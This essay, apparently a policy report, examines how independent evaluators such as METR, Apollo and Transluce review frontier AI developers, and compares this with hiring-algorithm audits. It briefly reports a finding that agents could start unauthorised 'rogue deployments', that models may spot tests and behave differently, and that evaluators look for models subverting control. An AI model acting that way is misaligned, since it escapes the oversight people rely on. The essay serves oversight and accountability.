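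Sensitivity matters because a clean result from a weak test proves little. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden problem, and that the test never raises a false alarm. If the test catches 90% of such problems, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If it catches only 30%, the chance only falls to about 7%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real sensitivity of Anthropic's tests.

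METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from sabotage by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but METR had it only because it finished its review after the release, and such evidence would not help in deciding whether to release a model.

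The May review was harsher. It concerned Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The evidence included a survey about the use of the model. METR thought the results were little help in judging the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

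The miscount probably matters less than the sample size. If all 20 randomly chosen people in a hypothetical survey answer "no", the true share who would answer "yes" could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. But a reader of Anthropic's summary could hardly have found the miscount, so it is a good example of what a reviewer with more access can contribute.

METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it, which could also be dangerous. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

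In both reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but criticized the argument for it, and in May it called the evidence inadequate. Anthropic could truthfully have announced both times that an outside reviewer agreed with it, but readers would not have learned from that announcement that METR had its own reasons for agreeing.

Anthropic revised both reports after METR received them. It had a new version of the sabotage report ready by March 3, 20 days after the date of the original. METR reviewed both versions of each report and recommends that readers use its review of the original. Under the pymetrics contract, negative findings had likewise stayed on record beside any fixes. METR also promised to publish another review if Anthropic's final wording changed in a way that affected its opinion.

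### The Frontier Risk Report

Anthropic was the only company involved in those reviews. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR persuaded Google, Meta and OpenAI to take part as well. The report assessed how each company was using AI internally, rather than waiting to test a new model. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with confidential information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them.

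The work then went through four steps:

1. METR wrote a private report for each company.
2. Each company decided which of its confidential information METR could disclose.
3. METR wrote the public report.
4. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft.

METR sent the companies the draft to notify them, and none of them had the right to approve the text. After hearing from them, METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information. These terms were a real improvement on those under which OpenAI had reviewed METR's work in 2025.

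METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could make one highly robust, but it expected them to get better at this in the following months.

The companies had given up their veto over the text, but any of them could still leave the project without METR disclosing it, at any point before that company approved the release of its confidential information. By then the company could have read METR's private report and would know how it was likely to look. The four named companies evidently stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether a fifth started and left.

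The companies could also redact or anonymize anything confidential about themselves. METR said at the top of its report that, except where noted, nothing it had left out was important to its conclusions. Without that statement, readers would have to guess how much each redaction mattered. But METR acknowledged that this judgment was subjective and that it had removed some interesting supporting details without noting each one.

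METR also said openly that it needed good relations with the companies, which was partly why it offered them the silent exit. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, although customers or regulators might want those comparisons. In some cases it dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, as most careful authors would. The high bar for contesting redactions matters more, because METR might have won some of the disputes it avoided.

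### The embedded evaluators' terms

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator whose staff work inside a developer, with nearly the same access as employees. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting such a team on an ongoing basis. The team would check whether Anthropic was following its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trained them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised the same.

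Anthropic gave the details in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company had given six METR employees equipment and workspace, and it encouraged its own staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment. It is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies the behavior of AI models, and Goodfire is a company that analyzes their internal workings.

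| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose all four, and must approve each Transluce employee who takes part |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | A topic agreed with each assessor |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, data and documents; Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides |
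| Redaction and delay | Anthropic can require redactions in categories set in advance, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, and for delays |
| Veto | None over publication | None over a whole report, but Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Termination | No end date in Amodei's pledge, though critics say Anthropic can withdraw access at will | Transluce's pilot ends after six weeks and Apollo's after four months |

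*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports some of the terms on Anthropic's side. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), quotes some of the categories that Anthropic can redact: customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. That gives Anthropic a reason not to stretch the categories, even though it makes the final decision on what they cover.

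OpenAI offers less access than Altman had promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the program much more restrictive than the pledge. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but welcomed the pilots because nobody was forcing OpenAI to run them. His *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) calls all four assessors good choices. OpenAI may yet close the gap, as it and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access.

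Transluce will study OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can publish results only about released models. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release, the public will not see some of the most important findings. Those findings will go unredacted to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as independent. The committee may be able to act on a bad finding faster than the public could, but outsiders would have to trust that it had done so.

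Transluce's other terms with OpenAI are better than any in the hiring audits of 2020. Transluce will list the access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If ORCAA, HireVue's auditor, had published such a list, nobody would have needed to argue about whether ORCAA or HireVue had limited the audit to one use case. Transluce can also take a dispute about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI will cover its computing costs.

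Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will look for signs that models try to subvert efforts to align or control them. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. This prevents Apollo from publishing rumors as fact, and a formal attestation is better evidence than the informal assurances METR had to accept in 2025. But an employee is most useful to an evaluator when they say something the company would rather not confirm. If OpenAI refuses to attest to it and Apollo can't establish it independently, Apollo can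 report the refusal and how that limits its conclusions, but not what the employee said.

METR will first look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI and METR agreed on the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. It may be very useful, but OpenAI would be stretching the term if it called this an independent audit.

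### A verdict without most of the evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, was an early test of how deep access works in practice. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic had probably about doubled the pace at which it was improving its models on well-specified tasks.

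METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This may be a good reason for a company worried about the pace of AI development, but a company that only wanted to keep its advantage over competitors would say the same. Readers can't tell how much each motive contributed.

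Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, which sounds broader than the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR may have done the work under a separate agreement. METR could still say that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their content.

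The assessment also shows how a reviewer can use a confidential document to check a public statement. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research substantially, but by a factor of less than two. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

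The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than two, but a reader could easily have imagined a lower number, such as 1.5. At a factor of 1.5, a company would make 18 months' worth of progress in a year, while at 1.97 it would make nearly 24. HireVue had used similar framing when it called its use case representative. This time, an outsider had read the fuller version and was free to publish a correction.

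METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. The redactions therefore matter more than they would if the evidence pointed clearly one way, because other experts who saw it might well reach a different conclusion.

Ajeya Cotra had made a similar argument six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). An accountant can certify a company's books because there are agreed rules for keeping them, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. Nor do companies make standardized claims about this that an auditor could confirm or reject. Cotra therefore thinks it may be too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", and wants the evidence to be public so that people can develop standards. Her argument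 doesn't require companies to publish every secret, but it suggests that a trusted evaluator's verdict can't replace public evidence for now.

### Job offers, investments and friends

Critics also question whether these evaluators are independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written in September before the terms of the arrangement were public, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

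The point about authority is hard to dispute. METR can criticize Anthropic in public, which could embarrass the company, but it can't order Anthropic to do anything. The point about social ties is weaker, because METR's reviews in March and May were quite critical of Anthropic's reasoning. But METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusions both times, so it hasn't yet shown what it would do if it thought Anthropic's models were too dangerous.

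Evaluators have begun to adopt a common checklist for disclosing conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, publishes it as part of a standard called AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found several gaps in the checklist. For example, it covers whether anyone on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor, but not former jobs or job offers.

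One person who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment and disclosed the talks elsewhere in the same disclosures. The checklist did not require this, so another evaluator could have omitted the talks and still complied. The pymetrics contract and New York City's audit rules have the same gap, since both let an auditor take a job with the client after the audit.

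Scientific journals commonly ask about recent as well as current competing interests. *PNAS*, for example, treats those from the previous 48 months as relevant. Under that rule, a contributor to the Frontier Risk Report who had recently left OpenAI would have had to disclose that job, but the report's checklist does not include recent employment. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors do require conflict disclosure and cool-off periods.

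Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, may be partly owned by OpenAI's main competitor, Anthropic, which invested in it in April 2025. OpenAI itself reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. It isn't obvious which way any of this would bias Goodfire. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over the company, and a small shareholder normally wouldn't.

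Bak-Coleman also argues that no checklist can deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Under Anthropic's strict written criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it. But a team that works in Anthropic's offices, on its computers and with access it grants still depends on Anthropic in some ways, however the team is funded.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

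An embedded evaluator also depends on employees' willingness to talk. On October 9, 2026, five weeks before it announced its pilots, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke company policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

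The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the researchers sent, to whom, and what OpenAI's policies allowed. The two accounts are also more compatible than they seem. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something with it without authorization, and a company can enforce a genuine confidentiality rule more strictly against people whose opinions it finds inconvenient. Neither account shows that METR did anything wrong.

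Whoever is right, the case could make OpenAI's employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator. A researcher who isn't sure what is allowed will probably say less than the rules permit. Clear written rules would help, and the November protocols include a section on discussions with employees. But the rules in Apollo's terms cover what the evaluator may publish, and employees would also want to know what they can say without risking their jobs. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions of the November pilots unacceptable.

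### Auditors for six companies

The federal government has also begun to ask AI companies to hire outside auditors, but so far the law does not require them to. On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?*. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

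As Reuters describes the pledge, the companies hire their own auditors, as HireVue and pymetrics did and as most employers and vendors do under New York City's law. Anthropic describes it even more loosely, as a pledge to "partner with" independent external auditors or evaluators, which could include organizations a company already works with. OpenAI chose all four assessors for its November pilots, which it has presented as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz considers that claim plausible.

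Another problem is that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. A company will therefore have to choose an auditor, and perhaps agree on the scope of the work, before it knows what standards its controls must meet. The auditor could revise its plans in February, but the contract might not cover the extra work.

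A bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would take away AI companies' choice over whether to admit outside evaluators. It would place government evaluators inside the companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The bill is closer to bank supervision than Anthropic's arrangement with METR is, although Anthropic compares that arrangement to bank supervision. Resident bank examiners work for the regulator, so a bank can't end their access.

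Government evaluators would have to compete with AI companies for people who understand frontier models, and an administration might have political reasons to be lenient or harsh. But government evaluators would not need a company's goodwill to get access to its next model, as METR still does despite its recent gains.

The bill is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, which would be the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027. Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

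## Which lessons from hiring audits carry over

Frontier AI developers have much the same powers over their outside evaluators as HireVue and pymetrics had over their auditors in 2020. But frontier models differ from hiring algorithms in ways that affect which remedies would work. The table compares the two fields on the seven decisions a company can use to shape an audit.

| Decision | HireVue and pymetrics, 2020 | Frontier developers, 2023 to 2026 |
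|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Each vendor chose its own | Each developer chooses its own, from a small pool |
| Scope | One use case at HireVue; standard models at pymetrics, without real applicants | Mostly one model's dangerous capabilities; since late 2025, some companies' safety practices too |
| Standard | The four-fifths rule | Often the developer's own safety policy |
| Access | Documents and interviews at HireVue; code and data at pymetrics | Anything from an ordinary user's access to a desk inside the company |
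| Payment | The vendor paid | Some evaluators accept payment; METR accepts only free use of models |
| Publication | HireVue distributed ORCAA's report; Northeastern could publish after a short review | OpenAI had to approve METR's reports until at least June 2026; newer terms mostly allow redactions and delays |
| Publicity | HireVue's press releases left out qualifications | OpenAI's system cards left out qualifications, but linked to METR's report |

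### Powers that vendors and developers share

A company that chooses its auditor also chooses a method. HireVue hired a firm that works mainly through interviews, and the firm's report contained no impact ratios. Pymetrics hired computer scientists, who did not examine whether its games predict job performance, because that was outside their field. An AI developer that invites only experts on cyberattacks will likewise learn little about whether its model manipulates people.

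In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes, and cited HireVue and pymetrics as cautionary examples. They warn that if a company selects and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and has to do little afterward, the audit may be no better than one by the company's own staff. This describes the HireVue audit fairly well but is too harsh on pymetrics, whose auditors read the code and could publish what they found.

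The company also limits the scope of the review. Pymetrics' auditors agreed not to compare combinations of race and gender, which later turned out to matter. When OpenAI asked for reviews of its gpt-oss work, it wanted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. That limit is understandable for a company about to release a model, but it rules out advice on any problem that takes longer to fix.

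A developer can let its relationship with an evaluator lapse instead of dismissing the evaluator. OpenAI's pilot with Transluce expires after six weeks and its pilot with Apollo after four months, so OpenAI can end either relationship by not offering another pilot. Pymetrics had less power to end its auditors' work, because its 90-day notice period covered most of the project.

Publicity has probably improved the most of the seven decisions. A reader can check OpenAI's summary against METR's own report in a few minutes, although most won't, and OpenAI still has the larger audience when it launches a model.

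### What refusing payment leaves in place

METR takes no money for its evaluations, so a developer can't threaten to withhold payment. But as Brundage and colleagues point out, an evaluator may still think that future access depends on favorable findings.

In one respect the unpaid evaluator is more exposed. If HireVue had dropped ORCAA, ORCAA could have looked for another client with a similar product, whereas METR can't study OpenAI's unreleased models anywhere else. METR could still pay its staff if OpenAI dropped it, though, and could tell the public that OpenAI had shut it out. The pressure may therefore affect which disputes an evaluator pursues more than what it finds. METR's reluctance to contest redactions in its Frontier Risk Report is an example.

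An evaluator that refuses developers' money also needs another source of funding. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, examines the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which include METR and Transluce. He argues that many of them grew with money from the effective altruism movement, whose donors have long worried about catastrophic risks from AI, and that people move between these organizations and AI companies. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Bak-Coleman also criticizes the forum's standard for letting donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Readers would want to know about those stakes even though the direction of any bias is unclear, since a donor who fears AI and owns shares in an AI company has reasons to want both a harsh report and a lenient one.

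*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as depending on arrangements for access and computing power, not only on the evaluator. One of its examples is Kenya, which got access by taking part in a joint government exercise to test AI agents. The public record doesn't show how long that access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. The paper recommends written terms that last several years.

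Multi-year terms would probably do more for METR's independence than any further rule about fees. An evaluator that already has access for the next three years risks much less by writing a harsh report this year. OpenAI's short pilots have the opposite effect, since each assessor will be hoping for an extension around when it writes its report.

### How frontier models differ from hiring algorithms

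Wilson's team could check pymetrics against a numerical threshold that pymetrics had not set. A frontier AI developer often sets its own threshold, so it has more control over the standard than a hiring vendor had.

Some outside standards exist. Brundage and colleagues compared company policies with the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with EU law. They judged that the Code fully covers deliberate misuse and unintended behavior by AI systems, while company policies cover each only partly. An evaluator who tests a model only against its developer's policy is therefore using a shorter list of risks than the Code's. But a list of risks doesn't include a threshold for unacceptable risk like the one the four-fifths rule set for adverse impact.

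**Tests by outsiders.** Anyone with an account can test a released model. Epoch AI did so with OpenAI's o3 and got a much lower score than OpenAI had advertised. Outsiders have far fewer chances to check a hiring algorithm, because an applicant sees at most one result. Researchers needed a company's cooperation and several years before they published an analysis of pymetrics' real applicants. Outside tests of AI models weaken the developer's control and give evaluators a reason to be careful, because others may soon contradict them. But they don't help with models that a company uses only internally, or with risks that arise before release.

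**Redactions.** A report on a hiring algorithm might contain trade secrets or personal data, but a report on a frontier model might also contain information that helps someone build a weapon. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default. A summary of the article by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists details they should still withhold, such as data on weapons and methods for getting around a model's safeguards. Withholding test material also keeps future models from learning the answers.

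Because so many frontier redactions are legitimate, the bad ones are harder to spot. Suppose, for illustration, that companies in both fields remove something merely embarrassing from 10% of reports, and that, independently, 10% of hiring reports and 90% of frontier reports contain something that should be removed. The chance that a redacted report had something embarrassing removed is then 53% for hiring but only 11% for frontier models, even though the developers behave no better than the hiring vendors. A reader who treats every redaction as suspicious will usually be wrong about frontier models, which helps a developer with something to hide.

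A frontier model may recognize a test from the prompt and behave differently, whereas a hiring algorithm gives the same answers the same score whether or not an auditor is watching, unless the vendor swaps the code. People also respond to being inspected. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients found the wards cleaner during inspection periods. A hospital inspector can arrive unannounced, but a model evaluator has to make the test itself look like ordinary use, which is harder.

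Evaluators can partly get around this by studying records of real use, the model's training and its private reasoning, but the developer holds all of these. So the less evaluators can trust tests run from outside, the more they need the developer's cooperation.

As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, at a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. They put Apollo Research at about 15 to 20 people and METR at 21 to 50. Having so few evaluators makes it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient one, at least if it wants one that experts respect.

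But the shortage also makes each evaluator more dependent on its clients, because there are so few developers. In other fields, a client that provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees may count as a threat to the auditor's independence. Six companies agreed in December 2026 to hire outside auditors. A firm that worked equally for all six and had no other business would get about 17% of its fees from each, which is above both limits.

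Developers can also use the shortage of qualified evaluators as an excuse to avoid outside evaluation. According to Brundage and colleagues, the EU Code requires outside evaluations only to the extent that developers can find qualified evaluators. A developer that defines "qualified" strictly might not find any. In its *Call for participants* (2026), the European Commission invited experts to a workshop on what qualifications and independence to require, and it has since published a report on the workshop.

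### Accreditation

Raji and colleagues recommend accrediting auditors. The audited company could still choose its auditor, but only from those a professional body had approved. They prefer this to government licensing, which tends to reduce the supply of services and has a mixed record on quality. Training seems to help. In one study they cite, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomized trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent.

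California passed a law in September 2026 under which a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown their expertise, independence and methods. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that the law doesn't require any developer to use one, and that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet. Kalkar and Chowdhury work for Humane Intelligence, which does AI evaluations, so they have an interest in how this market develops.

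Accrediting evaluators takes fairly little work, mainly writing criteria and examining applicants. But it might shrink an already small pool of evaluators, especially if the criteria favor large firms that are good at paperwork.

A more serious objection is that an accredited auditor still has reasons to please the client. Raji and colleagues found accreditation in every audit system they surveyed in which the audited party chose and paid the auditor. Gujarat's regulator certified its pollution auditors, but many still reported false readings. Accreditation can keep out incompetent auditors, which is worth doing for frontier models, but it does little to make auditors independent.

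### A right of access

Raji and colleagues consider auditors' lack of access the most significant weakness of AI auditing. They don't accept trade secrets as a reason to refuse access, because all the other audit systems they studied give auditors some access to confidential information. They point to the US government's tests of facial recognition, in which companies let the testers run their models through a custom interface.

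A legal right of access would take that decision away from the developer. It would also weaken the developer's influence over the evaluator's next project, so it may matter more for frontier models than for hiring algorithms. The right would need to cover the evaluator's notes and records as well as the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much developer control over them could undermine the assessment. Pymetrics' auditors, for example, had to delete the company's data when the project ended.

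Giving evaluators more access increases the risk of leaks. The theft of a hiring algorithm would lose its owner money and perhaps expose some applicants' private information, but someone who stole a frontier model could remove its safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Secure testing environments would reduce the risk. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one that protects both the developer's and the evaluator's secrets, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

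A developer could also comply slowly or selectively, and an evaluator can't demand a document it doesn't know about. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. Kalkar and colleagues would let an evaluator report "insufficient evidence" as a formal finding. If either rule had applied in 2020, HireVue would have had more reason to give its auditor data on how accents affect scores.

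### An oversight board

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for the firms that audit public companies, inspects their work and disciplines those that fall short. Raji and colleagues and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. That body, rather than the developer, would set the audit standard and decide part of the audit's scope.

There is some evidence that this works. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which PCAOB inspections improved audit quality by driving weaker auditors out of the market. But the rules around such a board can be expensive to follow. In another study they cite, public companies spent an average of $2.2 million complying with the financial reporting requirements of the law that created the PCAOB. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but it could put a small hiring vendor out of business.

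The best objection, which Ajeya Cotra raised about auditing in general, is that AI has no settled methods comparable to accounting rules for a board to enforce. A board that wrote detailed rules now might lock in immature methods. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, while standards bodies can take years to produce a standard. Brundage and colleagues propose setting lasting general goals and updating the practices often. That seems right, though vague goals also give a friendly auditor more room to be lenient.

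A board could keep the registry of audit reports that Raji and colleagues propose, with at least a summary available to the public or to approved applicants. The company would then no longer fully control publication. For frontier models, the registry would work better if evaluators registered each project at the start, because a registry of finished reports would not reveal withdrawals. The companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report, for example, could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it.

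### AEF-1

On December 4, 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 requires that payment not depend on results and that evaluators be free to choose their methods. It also calls for disclosure of conflicts of interest, the evaluation's scope, and any limits on access and publication.

AEF-1 protects the evaluator's choice of method and lets readers see the developer's other decisions, but it doesn't force the developer to give anything up. It is also the easiest of the proposals to adopt, since an evaluator can follow it without waiting for a law. If ORCAA had followed it, readers would have known more about how ORCAA and HireVue settled on one use case.

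The obvious complaint about the AEF-1 standard is that evaluators wrote it for themselves. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum, and OpenAI has since chosen Transluce as an assessor. Bak-Coleman adds that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose if a developer's competitor owns them, but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) is stricter. It says evaluators should keep full editorial control, have no significant other business with frontier developers, and not be owned or governed by them. It also says developers should embed several evaluators and let them report where they disagree. Current arrangements don't fully meet these conditions. For example, Anthropic can require redactions, which limits METR's editorial control even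 when the redactions are reasonable.

Still, a shared standard may work better for AI evaluations than it would have for hiring audits in 2020. A hiring vendor that disliked Cathy O'Neil's terms could have hired another firm. If only a few organizations can test a model for scheming, and all of them insist on the same terms, a developer can't get different terms elsewhere. This depends on the evaluators continuing to insist on those terms. It also depends on developers still wanting an evaluator that experts respect, because large consulting firms are entering the market and developers could hire them instead.

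### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit report state one of four levels of assurance, ranging from the lowest, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company says, to the highest, where the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Brundage, the lead author, works at AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI auditing.

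The levels would mainly affect publicity, because a developer could no longer present a shallow review as a deep one to readers who knew the scale. The paper also suggests that auditors should attest that a company's published summary of an audit is fair. This rule would have helped in HireVue's case, because ORCAA would have had to decide whether it accepted the word "representative", and readers could have learned from a refusal to sign. The attestation would add almost nothing to the cost of the audit.

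People could easily misread the levels, however. The levels describe how much confidence to have in the auditor's conclusions, so an auditor could conclude in a high-level audit that a model is dangerous. A company might still advertise the level as a safety grade, much as Harver presented compliance with New York's audit law as assurance that its tools were fair.

The best evaluators would also have to do little more to meet the baseline, since the paper describes the lowest level as the peak of current practice. The two highest levels would do the most to detect a dishonest developer, but they are not yet feasible. A developer could meet the recommended levels for years without having to prove that it had told the auditor the truth.

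### Pooled funding with assigned evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues would take both payment and the choice of evaluator away from developers. Their plan would work like this:

1. A law requires AI companies to pay fees into a common fund, as drug companies pay fees toward the US government's review of their products.
2. Qualified evaluators submit plans for each assessment, and an independent committee picks one. It compares prices only among plans that are good enough.
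3. The company can object that an evaluator is unqualified or has a conflict of interest, but it can't propose a replacement.
4. The fund pays as the evaluator completes agreed stages of the work, whatever it finds.
5. A separate reserve pays for repeat tests, which neither the company nor the first evaluator can veto.

The present system has been compared to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the rating it wanted could go to another agency. The best direct evidence for a pool is the Gujarat experiment, although it tested several changes at once.

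Money should not be the main difficulty. Suppose six developers each release six models a year, and each model gets a limited audit at the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate. The audits would cost about $11 million to $22 million a year in total, or $2 million to $4 million per developer. Deeper audits would cost more.

The shortage of evaluators is a bigger problem. Assignment worked in Gujarat partly because many firms could measure smoke from a chimney. If only two organizations can do a particular test, the developer can guess which one will be assigned, and each evaluator knows it will soon return. Rotation would not help much either. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which auditors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before, but also note that an auditor who moves on takes expertise along. More firms can audit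 hiring algorithms, so a pool of evaluators could probably start sooner there.

An assigned evaluator would still need the developer to grant access, so a pool for frontier models also requires a right of access. Some proposals would start with a voluntary fund. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, provide the first money. This would be faster than passing a law, but the companies could stop contributing. Kalkar and colleagues see the same weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta gave the board's trust $130 million, but the board depends on Meta for further funding.

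The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes combining accreditation and funding in one institution. That would be simpler, but Kalkar and colleagues would keep the two under separate management, so that the people who distribute the money don't also decide who qualifies for it.

Brundage and colleagues consider several ways to pay auditors and don't recommend one, because the evidence is thin. They find insurers promising, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. That incentive makes sense for ordinary harms such as data breaches, but it works less well for catastrophes, because an insurer never pays more than the policy's limit and so has little financial reason to care how far the damage exceeds it.

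### Legal protection for uninvited testing

Researchers who test AI products without an invitation often lack a safe harbor, a rule that protects people from lawsuits or other penalties if they meet certain conditions. Raji and colleagues report that Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. An AI company can also suspend the account of anyone who breaks its terms of service, and researchers may have to break those terms to test whether a model's safeguards work.

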